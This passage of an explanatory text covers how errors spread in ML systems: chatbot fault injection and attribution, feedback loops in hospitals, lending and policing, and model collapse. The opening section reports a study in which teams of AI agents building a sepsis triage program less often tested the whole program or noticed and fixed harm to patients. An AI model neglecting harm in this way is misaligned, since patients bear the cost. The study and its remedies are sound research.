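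### Agents that check less in teams

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents in a team check for harm as carefully as an agent working alone. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

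Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sensitivity 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, which was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A test of one agent, or of one team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how another team will behave.

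Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. All three behaviours were less common in the team runs with Mythos Preview than in its single-agent runs. Across the models, single agents' average advantage in sensitivity fell from 24 points to 4 after adjustment for these behaviours.

This fits the researchers' explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and none takes charge of the whole. The evidence is not conclusive. The model reading the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to quote evidence for every behaviour it recorded. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently helped explain the gap for only one model. Lower sensitivity also saves money, so part of the gap may reflect a different trade-off rather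 than a missed error.

The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help.

### When a better component makes the system worse

Errors can spread between systems even when an update improves the component a team is measuring. Suppose the shop's policy search finds the right page for 900 of 1,000 common questions. Staff know which 100 questions fail, and the chatbot hands those to a person, so the wrong pages don't affect customers.

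A new version of the search fixes 80 of the old failures but gets 40 questions wrong that the old version got right. It finds the right page for 940 questions, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 6%. But the chatbot still hands over only the questions on the old list, so the 40 new errors affect customers.

A component is backward compatible if the systems that depend on it still work after an update. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) is an early study of this problem for learned models. A simple measure is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. Here that is 860 out of 900, or 96%. Average accuracy doesn't show the 40 new errors, so before release the shop should list those cases and run the whole chatbot on them.

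Even a change that introduces no new errors can cause harm. For example, the hospital's staffing software might send an extra nurse whenever the warning model puts a patient's risk above 30%. If a recalibration correctly lowers many predictions from 35% to 25%, those patients will no longer get the extra nurse, so someone also needs to reconsider the staffing threshold.

Kim and colleagues give a more recent example with agents. Teams of Anthropic models that searched the web completed 42% of tasks with a weak coordinator and strong workers, but only 32% with a strong coordinator and the same kind of workers. Teams of OpenAI and Google models did not benefit from a weaker coordinator. Each configuration was tested on 100 tasks or fewer, so the 10-point difference could be due to chance. The result is still a good reason to test the whole system after upgrading one part.

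### Tracing errors through the chatbot

To measure how errors spread, the shop can log what each component produces, insert known errors, and replace outputs with correct ones. It should do the last two in a test environment with a simulated payment tool.

**Logging.** For each conversation, the shop records the search query, the pages returned, the draft reply, the payment request and the accounting entry, along with the version of every component. A shared identifier links these records, so staff can find every refund that relied on a bad page. The log should also mark text the chatbot wrote, since that text may end up in training data or search results (see "Feedback loops through a system's own outputs").

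**Inserting errors.** *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults are too rare or dangerous to wait for in production. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that inserts faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It records matching logs with and without the fault, but users have to compare the logs themselves.

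Suppose the shop takes 200 refund conversations and replaces the current policy page with the withdrawn one:

| Stage | Conversations with the error | Share passed on from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Policy search (error inserted) | 200 | |
| Draft reply | 150 | 75% |
| Refund issued | 90 | 60% |
| Accounts | 90 | 100% |

The payment tool's limits stop some of the wrong refunds, but the accounting software stops none. When the shop runs the same conversations with the correct page, 4 end in a wrong refund, so the inserted error adds 86 wrong refunds and raises the error rate by 43 percentage points.

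The 43% is the chance of harm once the error has occurred. To estimate the total harm, the shop also needs to know how often the search returns a withdrawn page, which it can learn from an audit sample. If that happens in 2% of refund conversations, it causes a wrong refund in about 0.9% of all refund conversations (2% × 43%). The inserted errors should be copies of real ones, because a page with an obvious mistake would make the chatbot look too good at catching errors.

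**Substituting correct answers.** The shop now takes 200 conversations that ended badly in production, corrects one component's output in each, and lets the rest of the system continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this for agents' failed runs and holds a step responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. This rule can identify the wrong step, because a language model may succeed on a second attempt anyway. If 30% of failed runs would succeed when repeated, three attempts would produce at least one success 66% of the time, even if the replacements had no effect.

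*ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids this problem with a placebo. It restores the original action at the same step, lets the agent continue from there, and compares the result with that of the replacement. For the shop, the results might be:

| What the shop substitutes | Conversations that now end correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (placebo) | 30 of 200 |
| The correct policy page | 120 of 200 |
| A correct draft reply | 180 of 200 |

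A perfect search would fix 90 more conversations than the placebo, and correct drafts would fix another 60. The last 20 fail even with a correct draft, so the shop should look for their cause in the payment tool or a later step. These figures are upper limits on what repairs can achieve, since no real search will always find the right page.

When correcting any one of several steps would make a failed run succeed, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) attributes the failure to the earliest of those steps. This is a reasonable way to find where the problem began, but a later step may be easier to fix. For example, a limit in the payment tool could stop wrong refunds regardless of which step caused them.

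In a large system, the team may not have time to try a substitution at every step. Yu and colleagues estimated how much of each agent's decline came from the agents before it, then attributed the fault to the agent with the largest unexplained decline. In tests where they had disabled one agent, this method identified the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. In a separate repair test, restoring the selected agent's instructions raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%.

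The shop can use the same approach to check whether the chatbot's mistakes affect its later replies. It takes conversations with several turns and makes two versions of each, one with a correct early reply and one with a wrong reply of the same length. If the chatbot makes more errors on later, unrelated questions after the wrong reply, its early mistakes are causing later ones, and it will be less accurate in long conversations than its first replies suggest.

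## Feedback loops through decisions and outcomes

People act on a system's outputs, and their actions change the outcomes that are later recorded. If developers retrain the system on those records, its earlier predictions have helped shape its training data.

The problem is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote changes continuously with the share a poll predicts. If the poll predicts 0%, the real share cannot be lower than the prediction, and if it predicts 100%, the real share cannot be higher. For at least one prediction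 from 0% to 100%, the predicted and real shares must therefore be equal.

### Retraining and stable points

Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in 2020. In their framework, the distribution of production data depends on the model in use. Write θ for a model and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that appear after its release. Retraining then means

θ_next = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ_current)

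and a model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a case with an exact solution. A video service predicts how many minutes people will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. The average outcome for a video is

outcome = a + b × prediction

where a depends on the video's quality and b is the strength of the feedback. If a is 10 and the service starts with a prediction of 0, repeated retraining gives these predictions:

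| Retraining | b = 0.5 | b = 1.5 | b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 81.25 | 6.25 |
| In the long run | 20 | Grows without limit | 6.7 |

When b is negative, a higher prediction lowers the outcome, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers away. The stable point is a / (1 − b). Each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from this point by b, so the predictions converge only if b is between −1 and 1.

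Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general condition. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount, and β measures how much a change in the data alters the gradient of the loss, which determines the direction of training. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must be bowl-shaped. For squared error in the video example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the size of b, so the condition again requires b to be between −1 and 1. A neural network's loss is rarely bowl-shaped in this sense, so the theorem can serve as a guide for most modern systems, but its conclusion isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

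Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can control positive feedback of any strength. With a penalty of size δ, each new prediction is (a + b × prediction) / (1 + δ), which converges if b is less than 1 + δ. When b is 1.5 and δ is 1, the predictions settle at 20 instead of growing without limit. But the average outcome is then 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40, twice the prediction. The predictions still rank the videos correctly if b is the same for all of them.

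If b varies, even the ranking can be wrong. A video with a = 10 and b = 0.5 gets a prediction of 20, while a better video with a = 12 and b = 0.2 gets 15. Hardt also applies this analysis to language models trained on generated text (see "Feedback loops through a system's own outputs").

### Why a stable point may not be the best one

In the video example with b = 0.5, the stable prediction of 20 is also the most accurate, because any other prediction would differ from the average outcome it produces, and the random variation around that average doesn't depend on the prediction. In general, a stable prediction isn't always the most accurate.

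Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose an applicant's true risk of default is 20% plus half the predicted risk. If the bank first predicts 0% and then keeps retraining its model, the prediction rises to 20%, 30%, 35% and eventually 40%, where it stays because 40% of borrowers then default. At that point, the squared error averaged over borrowers is 0.24. If the bank had kept predicting 0%, only 20% would have defaulted, and the error would have been 0.20.

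| Prediction | Squared error on data from the 40% model | Squared error after release |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A test on existing data would reject the 0% model, although it has the lower error after release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never count against it. They split a new model's error after release into two parts:

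error after release = error on current data + change in error because the data respond

For the 0% model, this is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. Reducing the first part is ordinary learning. Reducing the second is called steering, because the model does better by changing people's behaviour.

Reducing prediction error by steering outcomes does not always benefit the people concerned. In this example, it happens to come with fewer defaults, even though a prediction of 0% is plainly false. But a platform could reduce its errors by making its users more predictable, for example by showing them less variety. A team therefore has to measure both the accuracy of its predictions and the outcomes it cares about.

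### Predictions that prevent the outcome

The hospital's model has a self-defeating loop, in which a prediction leads people to prevent the predicted outcome. In the earlier example, nurses respond to every alarm and cut deteriorations from 40 to 20 among the 135 patients with an alarm, while the other 865 patients still have 10. Measured sensitivity falls to 67% and precision to 15% because the 20 prevented deteriorations are counted as false alarms.

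Retraining on the new records can turn this into a cycle. A retrained model would learn that patients like the 135 have a risk of about 15%, not 30%. If the alarm threshold is 20% and these patients are all alike, the new model raises no alarms for them. Nurses then stop making the extra visits, the number who deteriorate returns to 40 in 135, and the next retraining restores the alarms. While the alarms are off, the ward has 20 avoidable deteriorations per 1,000 patients.

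Real patients differ in how much prompt treatment helps them, so retraining would remove only some of the alarms, and it would tend to remove the most useful ones. Suppose half of the 135 patients have infections and half have heart failure, and 20 in each group would deteriorate without treatment. Prompt treatment prevents 18 of the 20 deteriorations from infection but only 2 of the 20 from heart failure. In the new records, about 3% of the infection patients deteriorate, compared with about 27% of the heart-failure patients. The retrained model would therefore stop raising alarms for the infection patients, who benefit most from them.

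*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem with a hypothetical model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to its predictions with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the model then seems to overestimate the risk. According to the paper, the models that lead to the most successful treatment may look the least accurate after release. Clinicians could therefore lose trust in them.

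Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that trying to correct the discrepancy by adding the treatment as an input when retraining can make it worse. Staff mostly treat the patients who seem most ill, so the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk. It would then raise the predicted risk of treated patients even though the treatment has lowered their real risk.

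A sounder approach is to predict what would happen under a specified treatment. For the ward, this could be the patient's risk if nobody responds to an alarm. That prediction would stay correct when nurses respond, and their responses would not cause retraining to lower it. But estimating it requires data from a randomised trial, or the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. That assumption is hard to meet on a ward, where a nurse may act on a patient's appearance without writing it down.

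Real monitoring data can be just as ambiguous. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports monitoring data for a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no trend for two and a half years, then may have started to fall in the last year of the study. Davis and colleagues note that a fall could mean that the hospital was preventing more readmissions or that the model's calibration was getting worse. Recalibrating the model would be right if its calibration was getting worse, but if the hospital was preventing more readmissions, it would erase the evidence of better care. Hospitals need that evidence because they use this model to compare quality.

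### Predictions that cause the outcome

A self-fulfilling loop is harder to notice because the accuracy figures look good. For example, a model might sort 200 seriously ill patients into 100 with a high risk of death and 100 with a low risk. Before the model's release, doctors gave all such patients an intensive treatment. Afterwards, they withhold it from the high-risk patients because they expect it to be futile, although it would have saved some of them.

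| | Everyone treated | High-risk patients untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 high-risk patients | 60 | 80 |
| Deaths among 100 low-risk patients | 20 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 80 | 100 |
| Share of patients classified correctly | 70% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, yet the model appears more accurate. The problem first shows up as poor calibration, since the model predicted 60 deaths in the high-risk group and 80 occurred. But if the developers respond by retraining the model, it will predict 80% mortality and look well calibrated again, even though the policy still causes the 20 additional deaths.

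This pattern can arise with an ordinary treatment and a good model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, AUROC cannot fall after release if the treatment helps everyone and staff now give it only to patients for whom the model predicts a good outcome. This holds however accurate the model was on past data, so even thorough validation before release gives no protection. In their simulations, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 with treatment effects of ordinary size.

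In the intensive-care review's ECMO example, the original model gives a stem-cell transplant patient a 9% chance of survival, just below the 10% minimum for treatment. Such patients then die without ECMO, and the model retrained on their outcomes predicts 0%. At 9%, a small improvement in ECMO might have changed the decision to withhold it, but a prediction of 0% gives little reason to reconsider.

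A prediction can keep people from learning how often a model is wrong, even when it doesn't change the patient's outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction does no harm. But the record looks the same as that of a patient who would have survived with treatment, so it can't be used to count the model's errors.

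*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Both ideas only reduce the problem. Doctors who ignore a poor forecast have probably seen something hopeful in that patient, so the survival rate in this group is likely to overstate how well the untreated patients would have done with treatment. And once nearly every hospital follows the model, there will be few outcomes that its predictions haven't influenced.

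### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some decisions determine whether an outcome is observed. A lender must grant a loan to learn whether the applicant repays it. Fybish and Susnjak note that the lender's later training data may therefore include only approved applicants.

This makes some errors much more persistent than others. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a predicted default risk below 20%. If the model predicts a 10% risk for a group whose true risk is 30%, the lender makes the loans, sees the losses and can correct the model. If it predicts a 30% risk for a group whose true risk is 10%, the lender makes no loans to that group and never discovers the error. Retraining therefore corrects underestimates of risk but leaves overestimates in place. The lender's production figures still look good because they cover only the loans it made.

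The shop would create a similar loop if its staff read only the replies the grader rejects and used their verdicts to improve the grader. They would find the good replies it rejected, but not the bad ones it passed.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use a mathematical model to show how far such a loop can go. A police force has one officer and two areas, A and B, and represents its records by an urn of red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day works as follows:

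1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, add another ball of the same colour.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols sent to each eventually settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The force could end up sending 90% of its patrols to one area, and its records would seem to justify that split.

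If the rates differ even slightly, the outcome is worse. Let the crime rate be 10% in A and 11% in B, so that a fair division would send 52.4% of patrols to B. When a share x of patrols goes to B, B's share of newly discovered crimes is

0.11x / [0.11x + 0.10 × (1 − x)]

which is greater than x whenever both areas get some patrols. At x = 50% it is 52.4%, exactly the right answer. But the force then sends more patrols to B, which produces a larger share of discoveries there, and so on. The only stable result is to send every patrol to B.

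Crimes that residents report weaken this loop, because they enter the records no matter where the officer patrols. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, giving reported and discovered crimes equal weight would send 53.6% of patrols to B, close to the correct 52.4%. That result assumes residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, regardless of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is noisy and varies by area and type of crime.

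They also propose a correction that leaves the prediction software unchanged. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% go to B, the force discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, officers would discover nine crimes in A for each one in B, and the correction would make the numbers equal. The force could instead keep every record and weight it in inverse proportion to the share of patrols sent to its area. Both versions fail if an area gets no patrols, because it then has no records to reweight.

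Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with crime data from Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols across the two areas with the most recorded incidents should have gone to the first area. The simulated urn allocated all patrols to that area when it used only discovered crimes, but close to 56.7% with the correction. They then ran PredPol, a commercial policing program, in the same kind of simulation. Without the correction, its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct rates, but with corrected data they fluctuated around those rates.

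### Evidence from real systems

Much of the evidence so far comes from theory and simulation. The Oakland study used real crime records but simulated the patrols. The radiotherapy and ECMO cases are hypothetical, so they show that harmful loops can occur, but not how often. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, know of no dataset collected specifically to study whether predictions change outcomes.

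House prices provide some of the clearest field evidence. The property website Zillow publishes automatic estimates of home values. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) studied what happened when Zillow updated its algorithm, which changed the estimates for reasons unrelated to the individual homes. Listings and sales responded significantly to the new estimates. After a home was listed or sold, Zillow quickly updated its estimates for that home and comparable ones, completing the feedback loop.

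However, simulations in the same paper suggest that disturbances in the feedback loop soon die out, as the simple formula predicts when b is below 1. If sale prices moved by half as much as the estimates, and the next estimate followed the sale price, a $10,000 error would shrink to $5,000 and then to $2,500.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment that tracked outcomes for two months. The recommendation algorithm kept learning from users' reactions to the intervention, and the long-run effects of this learning outweighed and even reversed the intended effect. An A/B test that measured only users' immediate response would not have detected these effects. A team that retrains its system every week should run at least some of its A/B tests long enough to span several retrainings.

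A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) illustrates how a recommender can drift in this way. Recommending an item makes a user 20% more likely to click on it, and not recommending it makes a click 20% less likely. The model starts without bias, but retraining on the clicks mixes the effect of its own recommendations into its estimates of users' interests. Its error stops growing after about 10,000 steps, at roughly +0.2 for one group of users and −0.2 for the other. Users may then keep getting recommendations that resemble their past clicks even though they aren't interested. The size of the error depends on the assumed 20% effect, so the simulation cannot show how large the problem is on a real platform.

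### Withholding outputs at random

Withholding some predictions is the most direct way to find out whether they change outcomes. The hospital could turn off the alarms for a random tenth of its patients. Nobody would be responding to alarms in that group, so the model's measured sensitivity there would return to 80%. Comparing the group with the other patients would show how many deteriorations the alarms prevent.

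Ansari and colleagues object that withholding becomes unethical once clinicians rely on a tool and it is part of standard care. In the hospital example, estimating sensitivity to within 5 points requires about 250 deteriorating patients in the group without alarms. The model would have flagged about 200 of them, and nurses would have prevented about 100 of those deteriorations. The measurement would also take more than four years if the hospital admits 1,000 patients a month. The group without alarms would gain 100 patients a month, of whom only about five would deteriorate.

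The objection is weaker at release, when nobody knows whether the alarms help and a hospital may be unable to train every ward at once anyway. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. The trial measures benefit directly, so a self-fulfilling model cannot pass just because its predictions are accurate. According to the intensive-care review, such trials are the best evidence, but they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. "Responding to a gap or a loop" discusses keeping a permanent group without the system.

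### Correcting for the effect of treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose a way to recover the model's true accuracy without withholding any alarms. It requires an estimate of e, the change that the model causes in the share of patients who deteriorate. On the ward, the alarms prevent 20 deteriorations per 1,000 patients, so e is −0.02. The corrections are

precision = observed precision − e / share of patients with an alarm

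sensitivity = 1 − share of patients who deteriorate without an alarm / (observed share who deteriorate − e)

For the hospital, these give

precision = 0.148 + 0.02 / 0.135 = 30%

sensitivity = 1 − 0.010 / (0.030 + 0.020) = 80%

which are the values from before the nurses responded. The share of patients without an alarm who stay well needs no correction, because the method assumes that the model affects care only through its alarms. The hospital could therefore monitor this figure directly. The assumption would fail if the alarms drew nurses away from other patients.

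The hard part is estimating e. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from how often staff treat patients and how much the treatment helps:

e = effect per treated patient after release × share treated after release − effect per treated patient before release × share treated before release

If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points on average, and the share of patients treated rises from 5% to 15%, e is −0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.02. The corrected figures depend strongly on this estimate. The hospital would calculate a sensitivity of 75% and a precision of 22% if it put e at −0.01, but 83% and 37% if it put e at −0.03.

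Ansari and colleagues simulated four situations, including one in which a new biomarker also led doctors to treat more patients. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones in all four. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, sensitivity without the correction was off by about 40% of its value and precision by about 65%. This check isn't possible on real patients, because their outcomes without treatment are unknown.

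The method assumes that the team knows every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, an assumption that no test can confirm. It also allows only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet apply to a model that scores patients every hour. Its advantage is that the team can take an estimate of the treatment's effect from earlier medical research, and that effect may stay the same when the model changes. The method is most useful where good trials of the treatment already exist.

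### Assigning predictions at random

Before a model goes into use, Gower-Winter and Krempl test whether predictions affect outcomes. They assign each case a prediction by coin toss, let people act on it, and record the outcome. If outcomes differ between the two predictions by more than chance would explain, the predictions affect them. Comparing outcomes under a real model's predictions would not work, because a good model gives high scores to people already at high risk, whose outcomes would differ anyway.

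They also calculate how many cases the test needs. If the outcome occurs in a share p₀ of cases with one prediction and p₁ with the other, the number per group at a 5% significance level is

N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

N is about 144 if a "low-risk" label leads to 20% defaults and a "high-risk" label to 30%, and about 3,200 if the rates are 20% and 22%. At these sizes the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test will miss the effect about half the time. A team would need to roughly double these sizes for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

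Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on its page at random. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The method can run on real data, but an item's position is not really a prediction, so the result is more evidence about page layout than about feedback from a model.

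The test can miss effects that differ between people. If a high-risk label makes half of the borrowers more careful and pushes the other half into default, the two effects may cancel out in the overall default rate. The test also requires outcome data that is accurate and available soon enough to be useful. On a hospital ward, random predictions would be even harder to justify than withheld ones, because they would send nurses to healthy patients and falsely reassure them about sick ones. The test suits low-stakes uses such as recommendations.

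Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be inappropriate to release a model if its effects are too small to detect at an acceptable cost and no other method can find them. That seems too strict for most uses. In the video example, a b of 0.02 would raise the stable prediction by only 2%. Their caution makes more sense where a small effect means more deaths, or where the system also determines which outcomes anyone sees, since in the urn model a difference of one percentage point was enough to send every patrol to one area.

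### Comparing successive retrainings

A team that retrains regularly may be able to estimate the feedback from its past models, without withholding anything. In Hardt's formula, b is the ratio of two successive changes in the predictions. In the video example, the predictions went from 10 to 15 to 17.5, so

b = (17.5 − 15) / (15 − 10) = 0.5

and a = 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10. The service can then calculate the stable point, 20, without waiting for further retrainings. If it used a penalty, it has to multiply the ratio by 1 + δ to get b. The method works even when retraining is diverging, so it could reveal a runaway loop after two retrainings.

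Estimating b from past retrainings fails if anything else changes between retrainings. Suppose a holiday raises a from 10 to 11 before the last retraining. The third prediction is then 18.5 instead of 17.5, the estimated b is 0.7, and the calculated stable point is 26.7, although the true one is now 22. Few services have audiences steady enough to avoid this error, so the estimate is best used to decide whether to run a randomised test.

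## Feedback loops through a system's own outputs

The loops in the previous section ran through people's decisions. A generative system can also affect its own later behaviour more directly, because the text it writes can return as training data, search results or notes in its memory. The shop's chatbot would have this kind of loop if the shop trained each new version on the previous version's transcripts.

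### Model collapse in a simple case

Model collapse is easiest to follow with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The "model" here is just a mean and a variance:

1. Draw 100 real values and calculate their mean and variance.
2. Draw 100 new values from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
3. Discard the old values, recalculate the mean and variance from the new ones, and repeat from step 2.

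The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. It is slightly too low on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. As Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, note, the expected shortfall is a factor of (n − 1)/n for a sample of n. The shortfalls multiply, so

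expected variance after k rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With 100 values a round, 100 rounds leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the original variance.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate but doesn't prevent the collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the average variance over many runs then stays constant, while the variance within each run still shrinks to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. But a 10% rise and a 10% fall together leave 1.1 × 0.9 = 99% of the original variance, so the variance shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. The mean also drifts, because every round adds sampling error and there is no real data to correct it.

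The number of rounds before collapse is roughly proportional to the sample size, n. With a million values per round, the expected variance would take about a million rounds to fall to 37% of its starting value. Collapse slows further if the sample grows each round, but according to *Context Collapse* (2026), it stops only if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds, so samples of 100, 200, 300 and so on would only delay it.

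Rare cases disappear first. If the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value and the mean has not moved, values more than two original standard deviations from the mean make up 0.1% of the distribution instead of 4.6%. The share within one original standard deviation has risen from 68% to 90%, so typical outputs look fine.

Words and topics follow the same pattern. Suppose the shop resamples its customer questions each round from the frequencies in the previous round. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a question that appears once in the original data has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round and an 84% chance of vanishing within ten. For a question that appears 20 times, the chance within ten rounds is about 3%. A question that vanishes never comes back, because no later round contains an example of it.

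### The dispute over replacing or accumulating data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data. They trained a small language model on real text, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. Later generations predicted real text less well and produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it would never have produced. When each round of training included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

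In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained small language models on short children's stories and had each model generate a new dataset of the same size. Error rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they only stood in for human writing. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

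A simple linear model shows why accumulation helps. If the data are replaced, each round adds the same amount to the squared error. If they accumulate, the data from round i are only about 1/i of the total, and the round adds about 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. Replacing the data with ever larger generated datasets falls between the two, with each round adding about 1/i:

| Method | Squared error after 100 rounds (first round = 1) |
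|---|---|
| Replace with the same amount of data | 100 |
| Replace with a growing amount of generated data | 5.2 |
| Keep all data and add to it | 1.6 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if error stays bounded, which is a different standard from keeping rare cases. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one image-generator experiment, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

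Both descriptions are accurate, but a bounded increase in errors can still be serious, for example if a shop's chatbot makes twice as many mistakes. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulation can prevent collapse but cannot make a model better from one round to the next.

### Mixing real and generated data

The 2024 experiments added no new real data after the first round. On the web, people keep adding new writing, but it is mixed with generated text that nobody can reliably identify. Turgeman and Tirer analyse this case for a normal distribution, keeping all data and treating real and generated data alike. They count a model as avoiding collapse if its estimates converge to the true distribution.

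Without new real data, the estimates never converge, but the expected variance stays above 1 − 2/n of the original, where n is the size of the first real sample. For a first sample of 100 values, it stays above 98%, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement. If each new batch includes a fixed share of real data, however small, the estimates converge. They also converge if that share shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

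Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. Once more than half of the new data is generated, the amount of data needed to halve the squared error rises steeply:

| Share of new data that is generated | Increase in total data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | 10¹⁵ times |

At these levels, identifying generated data is very valuable. In simulations with a million values, 90% to 95% of them generated, removing the generated values would have raised the effective sample size about a thousandfold. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on a mix of real and generated data. It improved on its starting quality whenever some of the new data were real, but when a large share was generated, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

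In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) extend the result to a much broader class of models, with the same standard of convergence to the true distribution. They find a similar slowdown when the share of real data is small. They also prove that if the real data come from a biased source, the model converges to the biased distribution. If the shop's only new human replies come from conversations the chatbot handed to staff, adding them to the training data will teach the chatbot about difficult customers rather than typical ones.

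It is uncertain how far these results apply to the largest language models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that large-scale evidence on collapse is limited, and its own experiments cover a single round of training on generated data, so they cannot show what happens after many rounds.

### Models that learn from one another

A model may also train on text from other developers' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from each source to each model that trains on its data. Under their definition, a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to the error of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

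In their framework, a source is stable if it never changes, like a stream of real data or a frozen model. A group of models is unstable if none of them learns, directly or indirectly, from a stable source. A model collapses if it belongs to an unstable group or learns from one, even through intermediaries.

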